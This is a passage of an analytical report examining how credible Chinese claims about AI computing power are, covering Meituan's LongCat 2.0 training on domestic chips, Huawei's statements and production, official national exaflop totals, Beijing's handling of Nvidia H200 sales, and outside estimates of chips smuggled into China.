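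### Meituan's 50,000 chips

Meituan, best known in China for food delivery, released LongCat 2.0 on 30 June 2026. It claimed to have trained and run the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips but did not name the manufacturer, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The company had an obvious reason to want attention, because it was entering a crowded market late and the government favours self-sufficiency. But unnamed sources had already put the cluster at 50,000 to 60,000 chips in April, GMT8 Press reports.

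This claim is easier to check than Huawei's statement about V4, because it covers the whole training run and comes with numbers. LongCat 2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters at a time, and Meituan says it learned from more than 35 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations,

almost the same as for V4-Pro. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 chips could do this in about 33 days.

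His answer assumes that the chip is similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, that it does useful work at 30% of its peak speed while training is running, and that, because of failures and restarts, the cluster makes progress for only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. A 910B's peak is roughly 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With that peak, the run takes 32 days if the cluster makes progress 75% of the time and 60 days if it does so 40% of the time, so 33 days is close to the best case. The formula also leaves out some of the computation, such as deciding which experts handle each token.

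Meituan's own figures suggest a slightly longer run. The company said the cluster steadily processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). At exactly 1 trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days without interruptions, or 47 days if the cluster made progress 75% of the time. Using 50,000 chips for 47 days comes to about 2.3 million chip-days. *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's official description of the model, mentions "millions of accelerator-days", which fits this figure better than Cunningham's estimate of 1.7 million.

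The claimed speed is modest enough to be believable, since a company that wanted to exaggerate the quality of Chinese chips could have claimed much more. Processing 1 trillion tokens a day requires about 67 trillion operations per second from each chip, or 21% of a 910B's peak. DeepSeek got about 340 trillion from each H800 when it trained V3, so Meituan's 50,000 chips were doing the work of about 10,000 H800s.

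Meituan also said memory was the main bottleneck because each chip had substantially less than Nvidia's H800, TechRadar reports. The H800 has 80 GB, so Cunningham concludes that the chip can't be a 910C, which has 128 GB, and is probably a 910B or something similar with 64 GB. In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs cites a practitioner who said Chinese chips often have less memory, so developers need more chips.

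Cunningham may be wrong to rule out the 910C, because it combines two processor dies, each with 64 GB of memory. If Meituan counted each die as a chip, its 50,000 "chips" would be 25,000 910Cs, which would have about the same arithmetic speed as 19,000 H100s at the conversion rate Zakaria uses. Either way, the chips probably came from Huawei, because 杨 reports that Meituan worked on handling errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips.

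Meituan was less open with its English-speaking audience. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it wrote that it trained LongCat 2.0 on "AI ASIC superpods" and "alternative hardware platforms". ASICs are chips made for a particular purpose, and Meituan didn't say there whose they were or where they came from. Perhaps it didn't want to draw American attention to a supplier that the US government has blacklisted.

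Nobody outside Meituan has confirmed that the run took place on these chips. The published model can run on either Nvidia or Chinese hardware, so having a copy doesn't show which chips Meituan used to train it. About 10,000 Nvidia H800s could have trained the same model in the same time. Still, the claim is probably true, because Meituan's numbers are consistent with each other, the claimed speed is realistic, and the memory problem would be an odd thing to invent.

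### Earlier claims

Cunningham's assumption of 30% utilisation comes from Huawei's report that it trained its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. That run is evidence that Huawei could train a large model on its own hardware before LongCat 2.0. But Huawei reported the utilisation figure itself and probably supplied Meituan's chips, so using the figure to test Meituan's claim means relying on a seller's account of its own product. Meituan's reported daily output does imply a similar speed, however.

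A much smaller project disclosed more about its hardware. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that generates images from text, trained on 224 K100 chips from the Chinese company Hygon. The report gives the chip's peak speed, its 64 GB of memory and the cluster's layout. An outsider could compare these figures with the model's size and the length of the training run. But a successful run on 224 chips is weak evidence that Chinese hardware can train a leading language model, because failures and communication delays become much harder to manage with tens of thousands of chips.

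### What would settle such a claim

Companies could make these claims much easier to check by publishing a few more numbers. DeepSeek and Meituan left different gaps.

| Disclosure | DeepSeek V4 | LongCat 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia and Ascend, named only as test platforms | Chinese, model not named |
| Number of chips | Not given | 50,000 |
| Run length | Not given | "Millions of accelerator-days" |
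| Utilisation | Not given | 1.5 times better than an unstated starting point |
| Failures | Training instability, but no hardware failure rate | Down by more than 70% from an unstated starting point |
| Memory per chip | Not given | Less than an H800's 80 GB |

Meituan has not reported how long it took to train LongCat 2.0, which is the most useful missing number. If it had reported 20 days, its chips would have needed to average 36% of a 910B's peak performance, counting time lost to stoppages. That would be a good reason for doubt, because it is higher than Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra. Meituan has published a training time before. In the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), it said it had trained an earlier model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days.

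The improvements in utilisation and failure rates are hard to judge without absolute values. A 1.5-fold improvement in utilisation could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 20% to 30%, and a 70% fall in failures could leave three a day or thirty. Cunningham attributes the same two improvements to Huawei, so the figures probably come from one joint effort and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

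Memory limits are harder to fake because they affect how engineers divide a model among chips. Meituan says it split the work in six ways, including one it created for LongCat 2.0. Other engineers can judge whether such a design makes sense for a chip with 64 GB of memory.

A determined company could still invent a consistent set of numbers, so logs from the cluster or an inspection by outsiders would be stronger evidence. Even these would cover only the run that was logged or inspected. A lab could do all its experiments on Nvidia chips, do the final training run on Huawei's, and accurately say that it had trained the model entirely on Chinese hardware.

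## When do Huawei and Chinese officials claim strength, and what does it win them?

Huawei and Chinese officials mostly claim strength when they address Chinese leaders, customers or the public, and they sound more modest when the subject is American sanctions. Claims of strength help win orders and investment at home. Belief in Washington that Huawei is strong reportedly contributed to one concession, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, but Beijing has kept most of those chips out.

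### What Ren Zhengfei told different audiences

At Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of private companies on 17 February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that China's worries about a "lack of core and soul" had eased. Goh reports this from an account in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The phrase comes from a former technology minister's 1999 complaint that China lacked its own chips and operating systems. According to CSIS, Ren also said he was leading more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

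A gloomier version of Ren's speech spread on Chinese social media before People's Daily published its account. In the leaked version, Ren called the industry's successes "superficial" and the next five years a "window of life and death", according to Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025). The leak is unverified. If it is real, Ren both warned and reassured Xi, and the newspaper printed only the reassurance. The authorities tightly controlled what the public learned about the meeting, so the published remark is better evidence of what the Party wanted people to hear than of what Ren thought.

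Ren sounded more modest in an interview on the front page of People's Daily on 10 June. A month earlier, BIS had warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. When asked about the warning, Ren said that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its individual chips were still a generation behind. In *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, Schneider (2025) writes that Huawei and the Chinese government have "every incentive to sandbag", or play down their abilities. He thinks they want Washington to believe that it would give away little by easing controls on chipmaking materials and equipment.

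Huawei had already lost some business because of its reputation for strength. Schneider cites a report that one Chinese data-centre company dropped a small planned order of Huawei chips after the BIS warning, and that executives at ByteDance and Tencent feared American scrutiny if they used them. Ren therefore had a commercial reason to make Huawei look less threatening.

But later in the same interview, when the conversation turned to China's prospects in AI, Ren called worries about chips "unnecessary", saying that stacking and clustering gave China computing results that matched the state of the art. The same readers saw both statements, so a change of audience can't fully explain the change of message, and the topic mattered too. Foreign readers could easily have seen only the modest statement, since Fortune (2025) presented the interview as a caution against reading too much into Huawei's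 progress.

Ren's two remarks are compatible, because a company can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips and does roughly as much arithmetic as 300 H100s. It also draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. So Ren had a point about what one system can do, but one system's performance doesn't show how many Huawei can build. Even "a generation behind" slightly understated Huawei's lag, because its best chip at the time was slower on paper than an H100, and Nvidia was already selling Blackwells.

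Huawei's executives are more confident in front of customers. In August 2025, Tao Jingwen, a board member, told a business audience in Guizhou province that China "should be able to largely overcome" the bottlenecks created by US restrictions. The title of Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, which includes a transcript, omits the "should" and presents this as something Chinese companies had already done. Tao was promoting Huawei's cloud service, and said it had installed more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou with a total capacity of 75.8 exaflops (an exaflop is a quintillion arithmetic operations per second). That is about 318 trillion operations per second for each card, almost exactly the 16-bit peak of an Ascend 910B. The claim is at least consistent, though it describes the chips' peak capacity rather than how much customers used them.

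In November 2025, Ren told contestants in a student programming competition that the world was heading for too much computing power. Caixin's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) reports that Huawei published the transcript three weeks later. A year later, Alibaba was warning of a shortage until 2028 and DeepSeek was rationing its free service. Ren could still be right eventually, but he risked little by making a prediction without a date.

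### Huawei's roadmap and its output

Huawei also projects strength through its published plans for future chips. In the latest version, presented at an engineering conference in 2026, each of the next two generations is supposed to double in performance. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would then be four times as fast as the current 950. Epoch AI calculates that better manufacturing will let Huawei fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. The remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from bigger pieces of silicon, or more of them in each package, and both make defects more likely.

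Huawei has begun to deliver on its roadmap, with the first version of the 950 in mass production by early 2026. It also openly gives specifications much weaker than Nvidia's. But its plans cover the speed of each chip and the links between chips, and customers also need to know how many chips they can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would supply about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Nvidia is expected to ship.

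Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Fast AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other. This is how Epoch AI arrives at 1.5 million:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
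| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

This breakdown may explain why other estimates of Huawei's output differ so much. Wing VC's limit of 250,000 to 300,000 advanced chips is close to what Chinese HBM alone can support, while the forecast of 1.6 million in Tom's Hardware is close to the total for all kinds of memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

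Poor yields and slow production make the shortage worse. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, Hindustan Times reports. SMIC gets far fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC. That is probably why Huawei shrank its processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. SMIC and its partners also take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. Chips started in December 2026 would therefore be ready around August 2027.

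Huawei's expected revenue is a rough check on Epoch AI's production estimate of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders it has already received. That is $8,000 per chip, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Half the units are the cheaper 950PR, and Huawei keeps many chips for its own cloud, which would explain some of the gap. Epoch AI may also have overestimated production.

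Descriptions of the chip's speed also vary. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, but Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100. Much of this difference probably comes from the number format. The 950 does 2 quadrillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic but only 1 quadrillion in 8-bit, while an H100 does about 2 quadrillion in 8-bit. Comparing the 950's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed can make it seem that Huawei has caught up.

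### What the national exaflop totals count

China's government publishes a national total for what it calls intelligent computing, meaning AI chips and similar processors in data centres. At a press conference on 20 October, an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced the latest figure, 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, which is 146% more than a year earlier (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*).

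The total is so large partly because it uses 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. An article published by the National Bureau of Statistics specifies this format for the June figure. In April, The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the March total of 1,882 exaflops with the Chinese machines on the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses a higher-precision format, in which the Chinese total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops and the ratio from 6,000 to between 400 and 700. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in what is counted rather than from secret machines. The MIIT adds up AI data centres across the country, while the Top500 lists individual supercomputers whose owners choose to enter, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best ones.

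The arithmetic precision used in official figures also seems to have changed over time, which makes growth look faster than it was. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites an MIIT figure of 90 exaflops at the end of 2024. Three months later the ministry's figure was 748, according to the Digital China Summit (2025). New chips cannot explain an eightfold increase in three months. An older official definition, published by the Beijing Municipal Government, measured computing power in 32-bit arithmetic, so the ministry probably switched to 16-bit at about that time.

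The change of scale can mislead anyone who compares the totals with official targets. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a goal of 300 exaflops for 2025, with AI accounting for 35%, or 105 exaflops. On the old scale, China had reached 90 exaflops of AI computing power a year before the deadline, which was good but unsurprising progress. The new total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops, which makes China appear to have reached about 15 times its target.

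The table converts the newer totals into H100e, using the H100's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion operations per second. The figures for June and September 2025 follow from the growth rates the ministry announced a year later.

| End of | Official total (exaflops) | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 760,000 |
| June 2025 | 789 | 800,000 |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1.1 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
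| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

Converted this way, the official totals don't look inflated. In ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, Zakaria's estimates for legal imports, Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China, close to the official total of 1.9 million for the end of March. The match is partly luck, because the estimate for smuggled chips alone could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of H100e. Data centres also may not report smuggled chips to the ministry. If they don't, the official total is about 40% higher than Zakaria's estimate for legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

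One jump in the series looks suspicious, a rise of 536 exaflops (about 540,000 H100e) in the last quarter of 2025. That is nearly the combined computing power of the 800,000 Ascends Huawei is thought to have made that year. Data centres may have reported older chips late. The December figure also comes from the National Data Administration, while most of the others come from the MIIT, and the two agencies may count differently. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that a third agency put the total at more than 2,450 exaflops at the end of July 2026. Set against the MIIT's figures, that would mean the total grew 12% in July but only 6% over the next two months.

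The official totals don't seem to include planned machines, because the 2023 plan defines computing power as the ability of data-centre servers to process data, and officials report what capacity had "reached" by a given date. The totals probably include idle machines, because the definition doesn't require servers to be in use. The ministry can't monitor all the servers directly. In March 2026, a national monitoring platform covered 1.37 million of the 1.88 million petaflops in the official total, or 73% (CGTN, 2026).

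English-language reports can give the impression that officials have measured how busy the chips are, when the figure counts racks in use. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities as 71.4%. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), uses the term 上架率, which the Beijing government's document defines as racks in use divided by total racks. That document also calls this ratio "utilisation", so the translator followed official usage and may not have meant to mislead. But a rack of idle chips raises the rate as much as a rack of busy ones, and the figure covers all data centres, not just those for AI. Multiplying the exaflop total by 71.4% would be a mistake, since the empty racks contain no chips to subtract.

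The totals are also a poor guide to how much computing power China can use to train leading models. *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90% of total computing capacity* (米, 2026) cites an official projection of nearly 10,000 exaflops for 2030, with 85% of it for inference. That would leave about 1,500 exaflops for everything else, including training.

The government's formal target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, which requires growth of only about 37% a year from the September 2026 level. At the pace of the past few quarters, China would reach it in about two years. Officials may expect growth to slow, or they may prefer a target they are sure to beat.

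### Why local governments overstate, and what the premier admitted

Local governments have more to gain from large computing projects than from heavily used ones. The 2023 plan called for building 50 AI computing centres by 2025 and continuing to publish an index of computing capabilities. It also called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where fewer than half the racks were full. A local government that wants permission to build more therefore has a reason to report full racks, even if nobody is renting the machines in them.

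Plans can be exaggerated much more than counts of finished buildings. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported from project filings that companies planned to install about 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in western China's deserts. If each chip counted as one H100, the planned chips would equal a quarter of all the smuggled compute in Zakaria's count nine months later. An ambitious filing could help a project obtain land, electricity and loans even if the chips never arrived.

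Chinese experts have acknowledged that some finished centres are underused. In a November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote that use varied widely between AI computing centres. It said that those built by local governments and state-owned investors in particular needed to provide more value. This admission is fairly credible because CAICT belongs to the official system that promotes the centres. ServerNews also reports that data centres in a national programme to move computing to western China are idle and have trouble selling their capacity.

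Idle centres and a chip shortage can exist at the same time. CAICT explains that training a large general-purpose model requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while smaller centres can handle inference and the training of small models. China had only 42 clusters of 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, and a lab that needs one can't use a few hundred idle chips in Gansu instead. By September 2026, policymakers had begun paying less attention to building centres and more to whether anyone could use them, according to CAICT's chief engineer in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

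Premier Li Qiang was unusually frank about the shortage at an international AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he named an insufficient supply of chips as one of the obstacles to AI development. Official figures at the time put AI capacity at almost 800 exaflops. His remark is credible because it undercut the message that controls don't matter. But it wasn't entirely against his interest, because a foreign audience could also take it as a complaint about American restrictions. He gave no numbers, so the remark is weak evidence of how severe the shortage was.

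### Why Beijing turned down Nvidia's chips

Refusing chips signals confidence more strongly than a speech does, because it means going without them. When Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's finance chief thought H20 sales to China could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in a single quarter if the two governments settled the matter, according to Geopolitechs. But Caixin reported in December that shipments still hadn't resumed.

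Beijing then gave up much more computing power by blocking the H200. The roughly 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026, or almost a quarter of the official national total. But the loss falls mostly on Chinese labs, and the officials who made the decision don't have to train models.

Industrial policy explains the refusals well. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they must order from Huawei and its Chinese competitors, even at higher prices. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed large orders with Huawei, and the price of Huawei's 950PR chip has reportedly risen by about 20%. UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Because customers have few alternatives, their orders don't prove that they think Huawei's chips are as good as Nvidia's.

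Bargaining could also explain some of it. If Beijing was holding out for a better offer, the strategy seemed to work, since Washington offered the H200 only months after Chinese companies turned away from a chip about one-sixth as powerful. But a government that only wanted better Nvidia chips would have accepted the H200. Importing it would take customers away from Huawei, so Beijing may instead want something Huawei needs more, such as chipmaking equipment or the foreign high-bandwidth memory that would let the company make more of its best chips.

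Beijing's refusal of the H200 has also been only partial. It authorised DeepSeek to buy H200s in early 2026, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026), and it told companies they could buy the chip when necessary. Some of the obstruction came from American and Chinese rules that a buyer couldn't obey at the same time. Washington required buyers to use the H200s inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, Tom's Hardware reports.

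The evidence fits a mixture of motives for keeping the H200s in Hong Kong, with industrial policy the stronger one. Keeping them there protects Huawei's sales and lets Beijing admit some later. The November 2026 rule on remote access will test this explanation. If labs lose the chips they rent abroad and Beijing still won't release the H200s, it must care more about Huawei's market than about the next generation of Chinese models.

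### Did Huawei's strength persuade Washington?

The H200 decision is the best evidence that looking strong can win a concession. President Trump approved sales of the Nvidia chip to China in December 2025. Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had concluded Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. If China could get similar systems at home, selling it the H200 would give it less of an advantage.

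Six months earlier, the US government had described a much weaker Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. That would be enough for about 520 CloudMatrix systems, with the combined arithmetic speed of roughly 154,000 H100s. Both assessments could be accurate, because Kessler's was about the number of chips and the later one was about the performance of a system. But the number of chips matters more for deciding whether Nvidia's chips would make a difference to China. Even if China can build a few hundred excellent systems, it would still gain a lot from 600,000 extra chips.

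Kessler's estimate was probably too low. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, four times his figure, and Huawei claimed to have more than 200,000 cards in Guizhou alone by August, though it had made some of those in 2024. One possible reason is that Huawei had stockpiled foreign dies and memory, so it could assemble far more chips than it could have with Chinese-made parts alone. Kessler also had a motive to choose a low figure, because he ran the export controls and a weak Huawei made them look effective.

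Even the higher estimate doesn't justify treating Huawei as a substitute for Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that two million H100e of Ascends would also be harder to use than the same amount of Nvidia's best chips. So if the Bloomberg report is right, Washington based its decision partly on an exaggerated idea of what Huawei could supply.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also been calling Huawei an enormously powerful competitor that had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. Schneider notes that there was little data to support this. Nvidia wanted permission to sell to China and benefited from making Huawei look strong, while Ren was publicly denying that it was. Huawei may not have wanted Nvidia to get that permission, because Nvidia's H200 competes with Huawei's own chips. Chinese labs were the likely winners until Beijing intervened.

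The decision is weak evidence that Chinese boasting works, because Nvidia's lobbying and the money at stake might have produced the same result without it. Huawei's reputation for strength had also led BIS to warn against its chips in May 2025, so belief in Huawei's strength can lead Washington to loosen one rule and tighten another.

When Elon Musk suggested that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie replied in June 2026 that it "won't take that long". This is a smaller example of projected strength, since Tang was only predicting an earlier date than Musk's. Hindustan Times estimates that Chinese models had been about six months behind American ones, and with that lag they would match the June version of Fable around December. Anthropic has released stronger versions since June, so matching that one would not close the gap.

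Tang's reply may have encouraged investors in his company, Z.ai. Washington tightened its controls again five months later, but Hindustan Times links that to the revelations about Huang's private life, not to anything a Chinese lab had said about catching up.

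## How do misstatement and silence distort outside estimates?

A false or missing figure distorts outside estimates most when an analyst builds a calculation on it, and the size of the error depends on the figure's role in that calculation. Copying one lab's wrong chip count may shift a national total by a few per cent, while a wrong guess about how much smuggling went undetected can change the result eightfold.

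### How a statement gets into an estimate

Analysts sometimes just copy a stated figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of about 500 large AI computing systems, drawn heavily from company announcements. The dataset includes only about 2,000 of the H800 and A800 chips that Nvidia made for China, although Chinese companies bought at least 200,000. That entire count may come from DeepSeek's paper on V3, in which the company reported training the model on 2,048 H800s.

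Analysts can also start from an earlier estimate and adjust it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. In his count for ChinaTalk, Zakaria assumed that these chips were mostly H100s and H200s and counted them as 140,000 H100e. But about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were older, slower A100s, and Epoch AI converts CNAS's estimate to 103,000 H100e. Zakaria's figure for 2024 is therefore about a third higher than CNAS's estimate implies.

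Analysts use other statements to set limits on what they consider possible. Zakaria raised the lower bound of his simulation after the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI raised an upper bound after the Financial Times reported that one Chinese reseller, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months. The new bound allowed for a single vendor selling 40,000 chips a year.

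Analysts have to fill gaps in disclosure with assumptions. Corvino's demand-based estimate for ChinaTalk assumes that Chinese businesses use AI models through developer interfaces about 40% as much as American businesses do. Such use is the largest category of inference in his estimate, and he complains that neither Chinese nor Western companies disclose much about it.

An outside estimate that leaves out a group of chips in effect counts them as zero. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that its data on who owns the world's AI chips had no estimate for chips smuggled to mainland China until 30 April 2026, so anyone who used the data before then to total China's chips left out the smuggled ones.

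### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total

Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate on 29 April 2026. The estimate covers chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI built two models to estimate this quantity, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains ("diversion") and one from evidence of sales inside China ("resale").

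The diversion model starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000, or nearly 90%. The other ten range from about 10,000 H100s linked to a company called Aperia down to six chips linked to a college student. The list excludes known failed attempts.

Epoch AI then makes three adjustments. It allows for chips that may never have reached China by counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It reduces the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, using a median accuracy of 80%. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks journalists and investigators have detected, using a median of 25%.

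A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Multiplying by 80% gives about 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation gave a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI guessed the detection rate for chip smuggling by analogy, based partly on rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It thinks chip smugglers are easier to detect than some other smugglers, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but nobody can audit a random sample of Chinese data centres to learn what is usually missed, as tax authorities can with taxpayers.

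The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI followed CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, they would have sold 120,000. Allowing for smuggled chips that bypass such dealers raises this to about 146,000. But multiplying the lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to 20 to 200 vendors because fewer reporters had counted them. Over the whole period, the resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

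Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model, and got a median of 660,000 H100e with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is higher than 615,000, the midpoint between the two models' medians, even though the average favours the lower model. Epoch AI explains that both models have a long tail of very high values, so averaging the draws raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range.

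The narrower range would be justified if the two models' errors were mostly independent, but the models share some evidence. Five cases appear in both, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips the Financial Times found on sale came from the Supermicro scheme. So the true uncertainty is probably closer to that of the separate models.

### How much depends on the detection rate

The table starts from the 282,000 H100e of alleged smuggling and changes only the detection rate. The last column uses the same middle values as the rough calculation above.

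| Share of smuggling detected | Before discounts (H100e) | After 80% accuracy | After allowing for chips that didn't arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The last column runs from 190,000 to 1.5 million, almost the same as the diversion model's published range. So uncertainty about detection can by itself produce nearly all of that range, and better information about any single case would barely narrow it. Epoch AI gives the upper limit for detection as 80% in its main text but 60% in a note. At 60%, the lowest figure in the last column would be about 255,000 instead of 190,000.

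A newly exposed smuggling case can raise this kind of estimate even though the chips had already moved. Without the Supermicro case, the alleged total would be 141,000 H100e, and a 25% detection rate would imply about 560,000 before discounts. With the case, the same rate implies 1.1 million, about twice as many. But an analyst who trusted the 560,000 estimate could equally conclude that investigators had now found half of all smuggled chips instead of a quarter. The indictment alone isn't enough to determine which conclusion is right.

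### Why three similar estimates are weaker than they look

Epoch AI compares its results with the two main earlier estimates, by CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025.

| Period | Earlier estimate (H100e, 90% range) | Epoch AI (H100e, 90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
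| Total | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The estimates are closer when measured in chips than in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips is 23% higher than the 378,000 it gets by adding the two earlier estimates, but its H100e total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. The gap is wider in H100e because the estimates make different assumptions about which chips the smugglers chose. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, partly because of what the Financial Times had found on sale.

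The ranges overlap heavily, but the estimates aren't independent. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

CNAS had to rely partly on people with a reason to exaggerate. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. It also cites a 2024 estimate by the founder of a Chinese start-up of more than 100,000 H100s in the country. The two figures match, but the founder may have based his on the same market gossip that the sellers were spreading.

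### Which figures don't depend on Chinese owners

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate relies on information from prosecutors, reporters, brokers and Nvidia's site checks, not on Chinese labs' accounts of what they own, so a lab can't lower it by issuing a denial. The diversion model has better evidence than the resale-market model because indictments often give quantities that prosecutors expect to defend in court, while resellers don't have to defend their claims that way.

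Estimates of legal imports are more reliable because they start from Nvidia's reported revenue. Nvidia could mislead people about where its chips went, but misstating its revenue would risk serious legal trouble. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also compares the resulting chip counts with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025.

Customs records also come from outside the labs, and they showed the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian figures for server shipments, but they only capture what importers declare. According to CNAS, chip sellers in China told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys, which would keep them out of the server statistics.

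Owners' statements matter much more for estimates of each company's computing power than for estimates of China's total. Epoch AI's ownership data relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and it doesn't track who uses the chips. Outsiders can therefore estimate China's total with more confidence than any one lab's stock.

### The supercomputers that left the rankings

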